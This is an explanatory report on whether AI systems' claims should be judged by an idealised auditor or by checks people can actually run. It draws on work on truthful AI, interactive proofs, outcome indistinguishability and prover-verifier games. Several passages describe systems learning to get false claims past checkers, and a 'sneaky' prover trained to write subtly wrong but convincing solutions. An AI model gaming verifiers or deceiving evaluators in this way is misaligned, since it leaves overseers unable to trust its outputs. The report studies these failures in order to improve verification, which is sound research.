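# Idealised and human-feasible standards for verifying what AI systems claim

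## What it means to hold an AI's claim to a standard

AI systems write research papers, plan schedules and produce mathematical proofs, and somebody has to decide which of the claims in this work to accept. A claim can be judged by what an auditor with unlimited time, skill and access could establish about it, or by the checks that real people can carry out. These two standards can give different results. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which proposes rules against false statements by AI systems, gives the example of a hunter-gatherer evaluating the sentence "birds evolved from dinosaurs". The sentence is true, but the hunter-gatherer has no way to find out without fossils or comparative anatomy. Evans and colleagues expect people to end up in a similar position as AI systems grow more capable, but they still want those systems to tell people the truth.

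In this report, a claim is a statement that an AI system puts forward as true, whether a single number or a theorem. The verifier, or auditor, is the person, institution or program that decides whether to accept it. An idealised standard is based on what an auditor free of human limits of time, skill, access and error could establish about a claim. A feasible standard is based on checks that identified people can carry out with the resources they have. Anyone applying a feasible standard must first say whose checks count, because the sentence about birds fails when the hunter-gatherer is the verifier and passes when a natural history museum is.

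The claim being checked must also be identified precisely. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking research that AI systems produce, distinguishes the claim from the artefact that a tool runs and the verdict that the tool returns. If an AI system states one theorem in its paper but gives a proof-checking program a slightly different one, the program can correctly accept the proof without verifying the theorem in the paper.

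Both standards compare a claim with the world, so they are standards of truthfulness rather than honesty. Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if whatever it states is true, and honest if it believes whatever it states. A spokesperson who repeats in good faith what others at her company know to be false is honest but not truthful. Research on AI lying often concerns honesty. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts a model as lying when it generates statements that it believes to be false. Testing for that requires some account of what the model believes, and for many systems it is unclear whether "belief" applies at all. Evans and colleagues give a further reason to prefer truthfulness as the target. If training rewards both honesty and a particular false statement, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe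 the statement.

### The limits an idealisation can remove

People who appeal to an ideal auditor may have quite different auditors in mind, because human checkers fall short in at least five ways.

Real reviewers have limited time and computation. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) consider a document of 40 claims, 2 of them false, and a reviewer who can check only 5 claims drawn at random. By their formula, a reviewer who never misjudges a claim still has about a 76% chance of missing both errors. The same reviewer would always find both with enough time to check all 40 claims.

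People may lack the expertise to check what an AI tells them. A patient whose chatbot says that two medicines are safe together may have a free afternoon and the full text of both leaflets and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right, while a pharmacologist might need only ten minutes to check it.

They lack access to the system and its data. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied papers written by AI research agents, which are systems that run experiments and then write up the results. One paper reported a value of 0.1000 for a particular model. The number occurs 24 times in the agent's own files, but human annotators who could look at those files concluded that it did not belong to the result the sentence described. Readers of such papers often see neither the files nor the code, and rereading the paper would not have helped them. (Audits of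 AI companies run into the same limit. *Position* (2026), which concerns the safety claims that regulation demands of developers, compares the access that the accepted evidence would require with the access that independent verifiers can get.)

People make mistakes while carrying out a check. In the same study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, one annotator labelled 72 numerical claims under written rules, and a later review found that 4 of the labels broke those rules. The annotator had the evidence and knew the rules, and corrected the labels after the review.

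Evaluators also have to judge before all the evidence is in. *Truthful AI* gives the example of a public health agency that wants its AI system to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 is airborne. An evaluator at that date, even with unlimited time and all the data then in existence, might have refused to endorse the statement. An evaluator a few years later would have had far more evidence. Evans and colleagues want evaluators deciding whether a statement was likely false to use everything known when they decide, including evidence that emerged after the system made the statement.

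An idealisation can remove one or more of these limits, which gives 31 possible idealised standards even before deciding how much extra time or expertise to grant. They do not all lead to the same verdict. An auditor with an hour and the agent's files might trace the 0.1000 to its source, but one with only the published paper could not, even in a thousand years. Researchers routinely make such partial idealisations. Bańka and Chudziak simulated a reviewer who was short of time but never wrong about a claim, using claims whose correct labels were known in advance. They did this to separate the damage done by too little checking from that done by bad checking.

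An argument for an idealised standard is hard to assess until its author says which limits on the verifier are removed. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, classifies the verifiers on which mathematics relies or might rely: a single mathematician, the mathematical community, a proof-checking program, and a person working with such a program. He also describes two hypothetical verifiers. A superintelligent verifier could check every decidable proof. An oracle verifier would not be bound even by the known limits of computation, and could, for instance, determine whether any given program will ever stop running, which no ordinary program can do in general. What an unlimited auditor could establish therefore depends on which kind of verifier is meant.

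Even a very generous idealisation may fall short of the truth. For example, the question of how common life is in the observable universe presumably has an answer, but an auditor with unlimited patience and every observation humanity has made might still not find it.

### Three jobs for a standard

People can use a standard to define what counts as correct, to decide whether to accept a claim now, and to assign blame afterwards. These uses are easy to confuse.

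*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives an example that helps to distinguish them. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, proposes a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The claim is correct if every session fits the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and if no two overlapping sessions share a speaker or a room. The schedule and the records determine the answer, whether or not anybody checks. In the paper's model, neither the organiser nor the LLM can look up that answer during the review.

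The organiser still has to print the programme. She can check some of the requirements, and if she finds a speaker called Lee giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sitting on a panel from 10:15, she rejects the schedule. If she finds nothing, she has to decide whether she has looked hard enough, and that depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. Bańka and Chudziak's rule is that accepting something after a passed check makes sense only if the probability that it is reliable is at least L/(V + L), where V is the value of accepting something reliable and L is the loss from accepting something unreliable. When the loss is four times the value, the threshold is 80%. If the reviewer of their 40-claim document began by thinking it equally likely to be free of errors or to contain two, passing the check of 5 claims raises the probability that it is free of errors to about 57%. That is well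 short of the threshold, so accepting the document would not make sense, even though it may be free of errors.

Suppose that the organiser accepted the schedule and discovered the clash only on the day of the event. The LLM had relied on a speaker directory that it had good reason to trust, but the directory listed Lee's panel an hour late. The LLM's claim was false, though the organiser may have been reasonable to accept it. Who is to blame is a separate question. Evans and colleagues trace false statements to developers who build systems that do not reliably aim at the truth, to people or organisations that instruct those systems badly, and to outside sources that mislead them. They would impose no sanction where the error came from an outside source that looked trustworthy.

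Someone can therefore hold an idealised standard for one job and a feasible one for another without contradiction, and *Truthful AI* does so twice. It describes a full procedure for evaluating a statement, then suggests deciding most cases by a simpler procedure that predicts what the full one would conclude. It also uses hindsight to judge whether a statement was likely false, but reserves penalties for "negligent" falsehoods, which an AI system could feasibly have recognised at the time. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) also separates correctness from responsibility. It argues that even an AI system able to verify its own outputs perfectly would not be enough for high-stakes work, because a person would still have to understand the content and accept responsibility for its use.

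### Soundness and completeness

A procedure for checking claims can fail by accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Soundness is an upper bound on how often it accepts a false claim, and completeness is a lower bound on how often it accepts a true claim that is honestly supported. A useful procedure needs both, because one that rejects every claim is perfectly sound and one that accepts every claim is perfectly complete.

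Suppose an AI system makes 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and a checker accepts 70 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones. The checker has wrongly rejected 30 true claims, and 5 of the 75 claims it accepted, or about 7%, are false. That percentage depends on the mix of true and false claims. If the system had made 900 false claims instead of 100, a checker with the same acceptance rates would have accepted 45 of them alongside the 70 true ones, and nearly two in five accepted claims would be false. To know how far to trust an accepted claim, a reader therefore needs to know how often the system is wrong as well as how good the checker is.

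Both errors occur in practice. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that tries to trace each number in an AI-written paper to the experiment that produced it. Of 85 numbers that the program certified, human annotators judged 78 traceable. This is a share of accepted claims, so it corresponds to the 7% above and not to the 5%. But the program left most numbers uncertified, and in two samples of those, the annotators judged 57% and 72% traceable. A reader who took "not certified" to mean "false" would have rejected a lot of accurate reporting.

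Observed rates of this kind are also weaker than soundness in the strict sense. A checker may have accepted only 5 of 100 false claims last month, but an AI system that learns which false claims get through could make only those. Zhang and colleagues therefore define soundness so that the bound holds whatever strategy the LLM follows, a requirement they take from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. They also point out that the two goals conflict. Each additional check is another chance to catch a false claim, but also another chance for a tired person to reject a true one by mistake.

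### What remains in dispute

Much of the disagreement over the two standards, though not all of it, disappears once each side says what it wants its standard to do. Hardly anyone thinks that the hunter-gatherer's ignorance makes the sentence about birds false, or that an organiser with one free evening must examine a schedule as an auditor with no limits would.

One disagreement between the two standards is over what to train AI systems for. Training on feedback needs verdicts that somebody can actually produce, so in practice developers reward systems for passing checks. This makes systems better at credibility, meaning that their claims pass the checks actually applied. Credibility matches truth only as far as the checks are good, and Evans and colleagues warn that a system will probably learn to produce some falsehoods if the people giving feedback do not reliably penalise them. A defender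 of the idealised standard will say that developers should aim at the truth and treat every check as a stand-in to be improved. A defender of the feasible standard can answer that no developer has the ideal auditor's verdicts, and that training cannot use a target nobody can measure.

Evaluators must also decide what to accept when no check exists. Evans and colleagues describe two bad options. If evaluators penalise claims they cannot verify, users lose the benefit of whatever the system understands better than they do. If evaluators presume such claims correct, the system can lie freely. Defining correctness by an ideal auditor does not help evaluators choose, since they cannot consult one.

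The last disagreement is over whom to penalise when a claim passed every check that anyone could have run and later proved false. Penalties give developers a reason to look for errors that other people's checks would miss. But they also punish developers who may have had no way of knowing the claim was false, and may lead developers to prefer systems that say very little.

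## The case for judging claims by what an unrestricted auditor could establish

Defenders of an idealised standard start from the premise, which few people dispute, that whether a claim is true does not depend on who can check it. The philosophers Moritz Schlick and A. J. Ayer discussed a well-known example in the 1930s, when nobody had seen the far side of the moon. Both were logical positivists, who held that a factual sentence is meaningful only if there is some way to verify it. On a crude reading of that view, talk of mountains on the far side would be meaningless. Ayer (1952), in *Language, Truth, and Logic*, first published in 1936, avoided this result by distinguishing verifiability in practice from verifiability in principle. Without a rocket, he could not verify in practice that the far side has mountains, but he knew what he would have to look for if he got there, so the claim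 was verifiable in principle.

In *Meaning and verification*, Schlick took "in principle" to require only that verification be logically possible, so a claim about the far side of the moon would be meaningful even if the laws of nature made it impossible to go there. In another essay, he contrasted the claim that the far side has mountains 3,000 metres high with the claim that every electron contains a core that has no effect on anything. He concluded that the claim about the core has no meaning, because nothing anyone could observe would be different if the core were missing.

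It became possible to check what the far side of the moon looks like on 7 October 1959, when the Soviet spacecraft Luna 3 took 29 photographs covering 70% of it, according to NASA's *First Close-up of the Far Side of Moon* (2018). The photographs showed more mountains than the near side has, as Linda Hall Library's *Mapping the Moon* recounts, and fewer of the dark plains that astronomers call seas. Those mountains already existed in 1936, so anyone who claimed then that the far side was flat was wrong, even though nobody at the time could have proved it.

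Schlick and Ayer used verifiability in principle to decide whether a sentence is meaningful, not whether it is true. A defender of an idealised standard can borrow their distinction between verifiability in principle and in practice without accepting their theory of meaning. Ayer also argued that no finite series of observations could conclusively prove "arsenic is poisonous", because the sentence covers an unlimited number of cases. He therefore required only that experience could make a claim probable. An ideal auditor needs the same weaker requirement, because otherwise almost every general claim an AI system makes about medicine or physics would fail, including the true ones.

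A claim about an AI system can also be false without anyone being able to detect it in practice. Theoretical work shows that some flaws in a model can be undetectable to every efficient auditor, meaning one with a realistic amount of computing power.

### A target that stays put

Suppose reviewers accept 90% of an AI system's claims one year and 95% the next. The system may have become more reliable or more persuasive, or the reviewers may have become more careless. To find out, the developer could re-examine a sample of claims from both years with better methods. That only makes sense if there is a right verdict that both sets of reviewers were trying to reach. If "correct" just meant "accepted by the reviewers of the day", the higher acceptance rate would by definition mean that the system had improved.

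The same reasoning explains why somebody might reopen an old ruling. Evans and colleagues want evaluators to mark many of their judgements as provisional and keep re-examining them. They also suggest that evaluators could cancel or reverse a penalty for a statement that later turns out to be true. Evaluators have no reason to reopen a ruling unless it could have been mistaken when they made it.

However, this argument supports some idealised standards better than others, because only the truth itself does not change. An auditor with unlimited time but only today's evidence may reach a different verdict when new evidence arrives, as the evaluator of the mid-2020 statement about COVID-19 would have done.

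### What an unreachable ideal is good for

A standard set by an auditor without limits may seem useless to people who have to check claims, because nobody can meet it. Philosophers have had much the same argument about rational belief. "Ideal epistemology" studies how a reasoner without human cognitive limits would form beliefs. Such a reasoner would never hold inconsistent beliefs, for example, and would see every logical consequence of what it believed. Non-ideal epistemology, as Carr describes it, studies norms that most people can satisfy most of the time. Robert Pasnau argues in *Epistemology Idealized* (2013) that for centuries philosophers mainly started from the ideal, describing the best knowledge people could hope for and then how they fall short of it.

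In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr (2022) considers the complaint that such ideals are pointless because, if every human fails to meet them, they cannot distinguish someone who weighs evidence carefully from a conspiracy theorist.

One answer is that people can fall short of the ideal by different amounts. Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) develops a theory of degrees of rationality, on which thinkers who approximate the ideal in the right way gain more of its benefits. Suppose a reviewer is 70% confident that a proof is correct and also 70% confident that it contains an error. An ideal reasoner's two figures would add up to 100%. If the reviewer pays 70p for a ticket worth £1 if the proof is correct, and another 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it is not, she loses 40p whatever happens. A colleague who is 55% confident of each, and pays 55p per ticket, loses only 10p. Neither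 is ideally rational, but the ideal explains why the colleague is doing better.

Carr argues that the ideal and the non-ideal "ought" rest on the same ranking of options but take different limitations as given. In her example, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6:00 p.m. But if it is 5:40 and she is an hour from the library, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. The two pieces of advice do not conflict, because the second takes her location as given and picks the best remaining option. Similarly, a reviewer with 40 claims to check would ideally check them all. If she has time for only five, her aim of keeping harmful errors out of the document is still a reason to choose those most likely to be wrong or to do damage.

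Carr also argues that a standard can apply to people who cannot meet it. Patients with somatoparaphrenia have the delusion that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else, even when shown proof that it is theirs. They cannot simply decide to think otherwise, yet it seems right to call the belief irrational. Similarly, a reviewer's inability to find an error may well excuse her for accepting a claim, but it does not make accepting it correct.

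People who accept this ideal need not, however, imitate an ideal auditor in every respect they can. Carr cautions that getting closer to an ideal may not always be better. An ideal auditor would make every possible check and never misjudge one. A tired reviewer who tries to be as thorough, but without the same accuracy, may do worse than if she had stopped.

#### Choosing among idealisations

Besides defending ideal epistemology as useful, Carr argues that only ideal evaluations are "normatively robust", meaning that they do not rest on convention or vary with context in a way that leaves no privileged reading. She points out that the word "can" is very flexible. She can grasp her ankles from a standing backbend if "can" allows for a few years of stretching, but not if it means now. A feasible standard for AI claims has the same problem. A reviewer may be unable to check a proof tonight but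 able to do so after a two-year course, and somebody has to decide which of these counts.

This is a good argument against treating any one feasible standard as the correct one, but it also counts against most idealised standards. For example, choosing an auditor with a year, a laboratory and all the developer's files is as arbitrary as choosing a reviewer with a free evening.

Removing every limit, including the limit on evidence, avoids the choice, but then the auditor knows everything and the standard is truth. Carr argues that a duty to believe every truth makes no sense. If you are uncertain of something true, the duty would require you to believe both that thing and the truth that you are uncertain of it. Once you believed both, the second belief would be false. Her ideal reasoner therefore reasons perfectly from limited evidence and can still be wrong about the world. The moon example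 supports truth as the standard, while Carr's argument supports perfect reasoning, and a claim can meet one standard and fail the other.

*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr, challenges the claim about robustness. It argues that philosophers cannot get robust norms from idealised epistemology alone, because they need to confirm that its central results also hold in other contexts. This seems right for auditing, since a rule that works for a reviewer who never misjudges a claim needs testing on reviewers who sometimes do.

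### How AI researchers specify the ideal

Work on AI contains at least three versions of the ideal. The simplest is truth itself, which Evans and colleagues use to define a truthful system. Because nobody knows the whole truth, they also describe a "ground truth process" for deciding whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false. They want the institution that runs it to have ample resources and to consider a wide range of arguments and data. The AI system and the people associated with it should be able to present evidence, and evaluators should publish as much of the exchange as possible. Evans and colleagues do not settle on a design, but they see lessons in courts, which let each side argue its case and appeal, in Wikipedia, which takes in new information quickly, and in prediction markets, which pay people for correct forecasts.

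These evaluators would still be limited, though much less so than an ordinary user. Evans and colleagues want them to understand any important topic at least as well as the systems they evaluate. In 2021 they thought a group of human experts could do this on almost all questions, but they expected that to change as AI improved. This raises the problem of what to do with claims the evaluators cannot check.

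A third version keeps the user as the judge but defines the right answer as the one she would endorse after far more reflection than she has time for. Evans and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that a user ask an AI system whether a day of independent research would significantly change her mind. A system can mislead people with carefully chosen true statements, and a truthful answer to this question would warn her that something is missing. Developers could test such answers by paying a few hundred users to do the day's research. They could not run the same test for a thousand years of reflection, although the longer period would presumably correct more mistakes.

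The three versions can give different verdicts on the same claim. Suppose an AI system tells a patient that a drug does not raise the risk of stroke, when the drug actually raises it very slightly and no trial has been large enough to show this. The claim is false when judged by truth. Well-resourced evaluators could not establish that it is false, but they might object to how confidently the system made it. The patient could spend a day reading the published trials and come away reassured.

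### Disagreement, cost and capture

One objection is that ideal auditors might disagree. Evans and colleagues give the example of how minimum wage laws affect unemployment, where people hold confident and incompatible views without necessarily having made an obvious mistake. If two careful economists with unlimited time still reached opposite conclusions, there would be no single answer to "what an unrestricted auditor could establish".

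Evans and colleagues reply that evaluators can judge how confident a statement is without settling the underlying question. Evaluators could penalise an AI system for flatly asserting that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but allow it to say that minimum wage laws do not seem to reduce employment much in most places, if it added that many people read the evidence differently. The system could also report things that evaluators can settle, such as the results of surveys of economists. Even the claim that the Earth is flat would be acceptable if the system presented it tentatively and noted that almost every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues recognise that systems might add caveats to everything they say. They expect users to find this irritating and to prefer systems that avoid it, which would give developers a reason to keep caveats to a minimum. They also worry that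 a skilled deceiver could mislead some users while sounding tentative.

A defender of truth as the standard can also reply that much of the disagreement comes from a vague question. "The effect of minimum wage laws" depends on how high the minimum is, where it applies and over what period. But if a particular country raised its minimum by 10% in a particular year, there is a fact about whether fewer people had jobs two years later than would have had them without the rise. Economists may never learn that fact, because they cannot observe what would have happened otherwise. I think this reply works, but only because it leaves the auditor out of the standard. Perfect reasoners who start from different assumptions can disagree for as long as the evidence is incomplete, so a standard that refers to an auditor has to specify the auditor's starting assumptions.

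Another objection is that nobody can apply the standard. Evans and colleagues answer with a system of tiers, in which anyone can run cheap public software on a mildly suspicious statement, and few cases would reach the top tier, an exhaustive investigation. Evaluators could therefore afford to appoint expert panels for those cases, or to give juries of randomly chosen people enough time to learn about the issue. If a full investigation costs £5,000, investigating 10,000 disputed statements would cost £50 million, but investigating a random 100 would cost £500,000. If the software agreed with the investigators in 92 of those 100 cases, users would know roughly how far to trust it on the other 9,900.

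Tiers make the standard much more practical because they let evaluators apply the best available investigation with fewer resources, but the investigators at the top are still people with limits. If they share a mistaken belief, the software will learn to predict the mistake, and its high rate of agreement with them will make it look reliable. Measuring how close their investigations come to the truth therefore requires other evidence.

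The most worrying objection is about the power of an official body that rules on what AI systems may assert. It would influence what a great many people read, and it could present its rulings as the truth. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture such a body and use it for propaganda or censorship, and that even without bad intent, its rulings could fix today's opinions in place. Capture is a particular danger where the evidence is ambiguous, as with the minimum wage, because a biased ruling is hard to expose. But powerful groups may also pressure evaluators on questions where the evidence is clear, such as evolution and intelligent design.

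Evans and colleagues propose protections under which evaluators would concentrate on egregious falsehoods, avoid treating past rulings as strong precedents, and let AI systems put forward unorthodox theories. The rules would apply only to AI systems, not to human speech. A defender of the idealised standard can add that it makes correctness depend on the facts, so anyone can argue that the official body has made a mistake, whereas the body could not be wrong if a correct claim were defined as one it accepts.

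This reply works as a defence of the definition of correctness, but it does not remove the danger. A body that announces "this is false" claims more authority than one that announces "two reviewers spent a day on this and found no support for it", even if both did the same work. Feasible standards carry some of this danger too, because whoever decides which reviewers count also has power, but they make it easier for outsiders to see what a ruling is based on. People who want to define correctness by the truth can therefore still insist that evaluators report the checks they made.

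### The price of never making a false claim

If truth is the standard, developers may want a system that never makes a false claim. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (FORC 2026), Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that such a system cannot be both trusted and capable of human-level reasoning. They consider AI systems that receive a problem and either answer it or abstain. A system is *accurate* if it never answers incorrectly. If the system behaves randomly, every answer it has some chance of giving must be correct. A group of people *trust* the system if they all assume that it is accurate, whether because of a mathematical proof, long testing or a mistake. It is a *human-level reasoning* system if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, it has at least some chance of solving the problem.

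Their main theorem is that a system that is accurate and trusted by some group of people cannot be a human-level reasoning system. They prove it for three tasks: checking programs, planning, and finding whether one point in a network can be reached from another.

The proof for checking programs adapts the work of the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Suppose the AI system must determine whether a given program always finishes running. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, that takes as input a program P and a log of the AI system's work on P. G first checks that each step in the log is one the AI system could have taken. If every step passes and the log ends with the verdict that P always finishes, G runs P on this same input and returns a different output from P's. Otherwise, G stops immediately.

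If the AI system is accurate, G always finishes, because it only runs programs that the system has correctly certified. Anyone who trusts the system can conclude this, but an accurate system must itself abstain. If it certified that G always finishes, someone could give G a copy of G along with the log of that verdict, and G would have to return an output different from its own output, which is impossible. Someone who doubts the system's accuracy cannot conclude that G always finishes, because a wrong certificate might send G into an endless run.

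Retraining the system to handle G does not solve the problem, because the same construction produces a new program that defeats the retrained system. Considering only finite tasks does not help either. Panigrahy and Sharan show how to construct a program for any time limit such that people who trust the system can easily prove the program will not finish within the limit. An accurate system must abstain on this program unless the system runs for nearly as long as the limit.

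A trusted system that checks programs with perfect soundness must leave some true claims unendorsed, including some that people can prove. This does not count against truth as a standard. If the system is accurate, G always finishes even though the system cannot certify this, and a system that abstains has made no false claim. Abstaining does make the system less useful, but Panigrahy and Sharan do not estimate how often it would have to abstain. They note that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The problems it cannot solve in their proofs refer to the system itself, and they suggest that such self-reference may not be far-fetched once systems have general-purpose abilities.

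In ordinary use, caution would probably rule out far more true answers than this theorem does. Suppose a system faces 1,000 questions and has a 95% chance of being right on each. If it must never make a false claim, it has to abstain on all of them, which avoids about 50 false answers but loses about 950 true ones. Letting it answer with a stated probability would recover most of that value. Panigrahy and Sharan show that this still does not solve the problem completely. If a system always finishes running and its stated probabilities are always within 25 percentage points of the real ones, there is a program on which it always abstains, even though the program provably has at least a 99% chance of finishing.

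## The case for judging claims by checks people can carry out

A conference organiser deciding whether to print an AI system's schedule cannot consult an auditor who has no limits. If her only rule is "accept the schedule if it is free of conflicts", she doesn't know how to check it. With a rule such as "compare 20 sessions with the speakers' records, and reject the schedule if you find a clash", she knows how to start and when to stop. Defenders of a feasible standard think a standard should above all guide decisions like hers.

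They also doubt that a standard nobody can apply will deter anyone. Suppose a developer must pay £100,000 whenever evaluators catch its system making a false claim. If they catch one false claim in ten, each false claim costs the developer £10,000 on average, so it has a reason to spend up to that amount on preventing one. If nobody can detect some false claims, the developer expects to pay nothing for them, however strictly the rules define truth.

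Third, defenders of a feasible standard want people to accept claims on grounds they actually have, even if those grounds are second-hand, like a pharmacist's advice. Suppose two patients' chatbots correctly tell them that two medicines are safe together. One patient asks a pharmacist before taking them. The other trusts the chatbot without knowing how often it is wrong. Both accept a true claim, so truth alone does not distinguish their decisions, but only the first patient would have been likely to find out if the chatbot had been wrong.

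Many philosophers also hold that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Robin McKenna's book *Non-Ideal Epistemology* (2023) defends an approach to knowledge that starts from people and institutions as they are. On that approach, the principle should cover verifiers too, so an organiser with one free evening has no duty to run checks that would take a month. Carr's example of patients who cannot give up a delusion suggests that a belief can be irrational even when the believer cannot help it, but calling a belief irrational is different from telling someone what to do. The principle limits what anyone can demand of a verifier. It does not settle whether the organiser's schedule contains a clash.

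Financial auditors already work to a feasible standard. International Standard on Auditing 200 requires them to obtain "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of assurance, that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement. An auditor who did the required work competently has met the standard even if a well-hidden fraud later comes to light. This approach may be harder to rely on with AI systems, because developers can train a system on a checker's verdicts until it produces whatever the checker will accept, whereas a company cannot submit a million versions of its accounts to see which ones the auditor signs.

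### Rewarding work that is easy to check

A feasible standard gives developers a reason to build systems whose work people can check. Suppose two AI systems correctly report that a company's revenue grew by 12%. One gives only the figure, while the other adds the page of the annual report and the two numbers it compared. An ideal auditor would mark both reports correct, so the second developer would get no credit for the extra information. A reader with five minutes can confirm only the second system's report, so a standard based on her checks would favour that system.

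According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that AI assistance improves people's decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify. Not every explanation does this. For example, an AI system that recommends refusing a loan might explain that it gave most weight to the applicant's income, which does little to help a loan officer judge whether the recommendation is right. If the system instead points out that the salary on the application form is higher than the one on the payslip, she can compare the two documents.

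Zhang and colleagues add that a model's account of its own reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer, and may omit factors that biased that answer. They therefore look for evidence about the claim itself, which a user can check without knowing what happens inside the model. Explanations that merely sound good sometimes lead people to accept wrong answers.

Companies' claims about their own AI systems are a different subject, but they show how much the ability to check a claim can depend on how it is presented. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, using only the information released alongside them. Only 21% were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of test procedures and lack of access to the relevant evaluation context. The companies could fix the first two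 by writing more carefully. A standard based on an auditor with full access to the company would give them little reason to do so, since that auditor could look up whatever the documents left out.

### A precise standard for predictions

The phrase "checks that people can carry out" is vague, but for predictions we can define exactly what it means to pass them. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies programs that assign a probability to an event, such as a patient surviving for five years. Nobody can observe whether a patient's chance was really 70%, because she either survives or does not. Dwork and colleagues therefore ask whether an auditor could distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random according to the program's predictions.

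Call a randomly chosen patient *i*, and let *o* be her real outcome, which is 1 if she recovers and 0 if she does not. To get a simulated outcome, *õ*, ignore what really happened and toss a biased coin that comes up 1 with the probability that the program, *p*, predicts for her. An auditor, *A*, is a procedure that takes a patient and an outcome and returns 1 or 0. Given a class of auditors and a tolerance ε, the program passes if every auditor in the class satisfies

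|Pr[A(i, o; p) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε

The first probability is how often the auditor returns 1 on real outcomes, and the second is how often it does on simulated ones. The *p* after each semicolon stands for whatever access the auditor has to the program. If the gap between the two probabilities is small for every auditor in the class, none of them can show from the outcomes that the predictions are wrong by more than the tolerance.

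Suppose 70% of patients are certain to recover and 30% are certain not to, and the program predicts 70% for everyone. (Dwork and colleagues use a similar example with two equal groups.) An auditor who cannot tell the groups apart finds recoveries in 70% of both real and simulated cases, so the gap is zero and the program passes.

Now suppose another auditor has a blood test that separates the groups. She can return 1 whenever a patient from the first group recovers or a patient from the second does not. This happens in every real case, but in the simulated cases it happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The gap is 0.42, so the program fails at any tolerance below that.

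The patients and predictions are the same in both cases, and only the auditor has changed. The program would fail both times under a standard that compared each prediction with the patient's true prospects. But before anyone invents the blood test, "70%" may be the most useful prediction a program could give a doctor, and a feasible standard allows it.

Auditors can also differ in how much access they have. Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access, using the example of a medical board that audits a program that predicts survival.

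| Level | What the board can use |
|---|---|
| No access | Patients' files, each with a real or simulated outcome |
| Sample access | The files, plus the program's prediction for each patient in them |
| Oracle access | All of the above, plus the program's prediction for any other patient the board asks about |
| Code access | All of the above, plus the program's code |

Passing at the second level is closely related to multi-calibration, which means that a program's predictions match the observed frequencies within every group the auditors can pick out. For instance, among women over 60 to whom the program gives a 70% chance of recovery, about 70% should recover. The program in the example fails once the blood test is available, because everyone in the first group recovers and nobody in the second does.

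Developers can use the audits to improve a program. Dwork and colleagues start with any predictor and look for an auditor who can distinguish its simulated outcomes from the real ones. If they find one, they adjust the predictions in the direction her test shows, then audit again. In the blood-test example, they would raise predictions for the first group and lower them for the second. Dwork and colleagues prove that, after a limited number of rounds, this process produces a program that passes.

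At the two lower levels of access, the finished program need not be much more complex than the auditors' tests. At the oracle level, where auditors can query the program, it may have to be far more complex, given plausible assumptions about which computing problems are hard. This is because querying a program lets auditors run much stronger tests with the same computing power. Dwork and colleagues conclude that if courts use programs to predict risk, auditors should at least be able to query them, rather than having to rely on past predictions.

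Passing still does not mean that the predictions are correct. Dwork and colleagues point out that developers could learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient auditor can detect. The tolerance can also hide errors. Suppose a program is right about 98% of patients but gives the other 2% a 70% chance of recovery, although none of them will recover. Even an auditor who can identify these patients gets a gap of only 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the program would pass.

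This standard also needs similar cases with known outcomes, so it suits medical forecasts but does not help much with a single theorem or the argument of one research paper.

### Training a system to show its work

When a claim rests on an argument, developers can try to train systems to write arguments that weaker checkers can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old. They call reasoning *legible* if it is clear and easy to check. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school maths problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how convincing they were. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

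In each round of training, the researchers first train the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. They then train the prover in two roles, rewarding it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convince the verifier and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convince it. In the next round, they train a new verifier on a mixture that includes these solutions, so a trick that worked before is less likely to work again.

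The sneaky solutions became subtler over time. In a late-round example, the prover had to work out how much paint would cover 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it concluded that four gallons were needed instead of three. The rest of the solution followed sensibly from this mistake.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model could check would also be easier for people to check. In their main study, 75 raters made 15,983 judgements, with up to 45 seconds for each solution. For comparison, the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, even when the answers were right. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), raters made nearly twice as many errors on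 such highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

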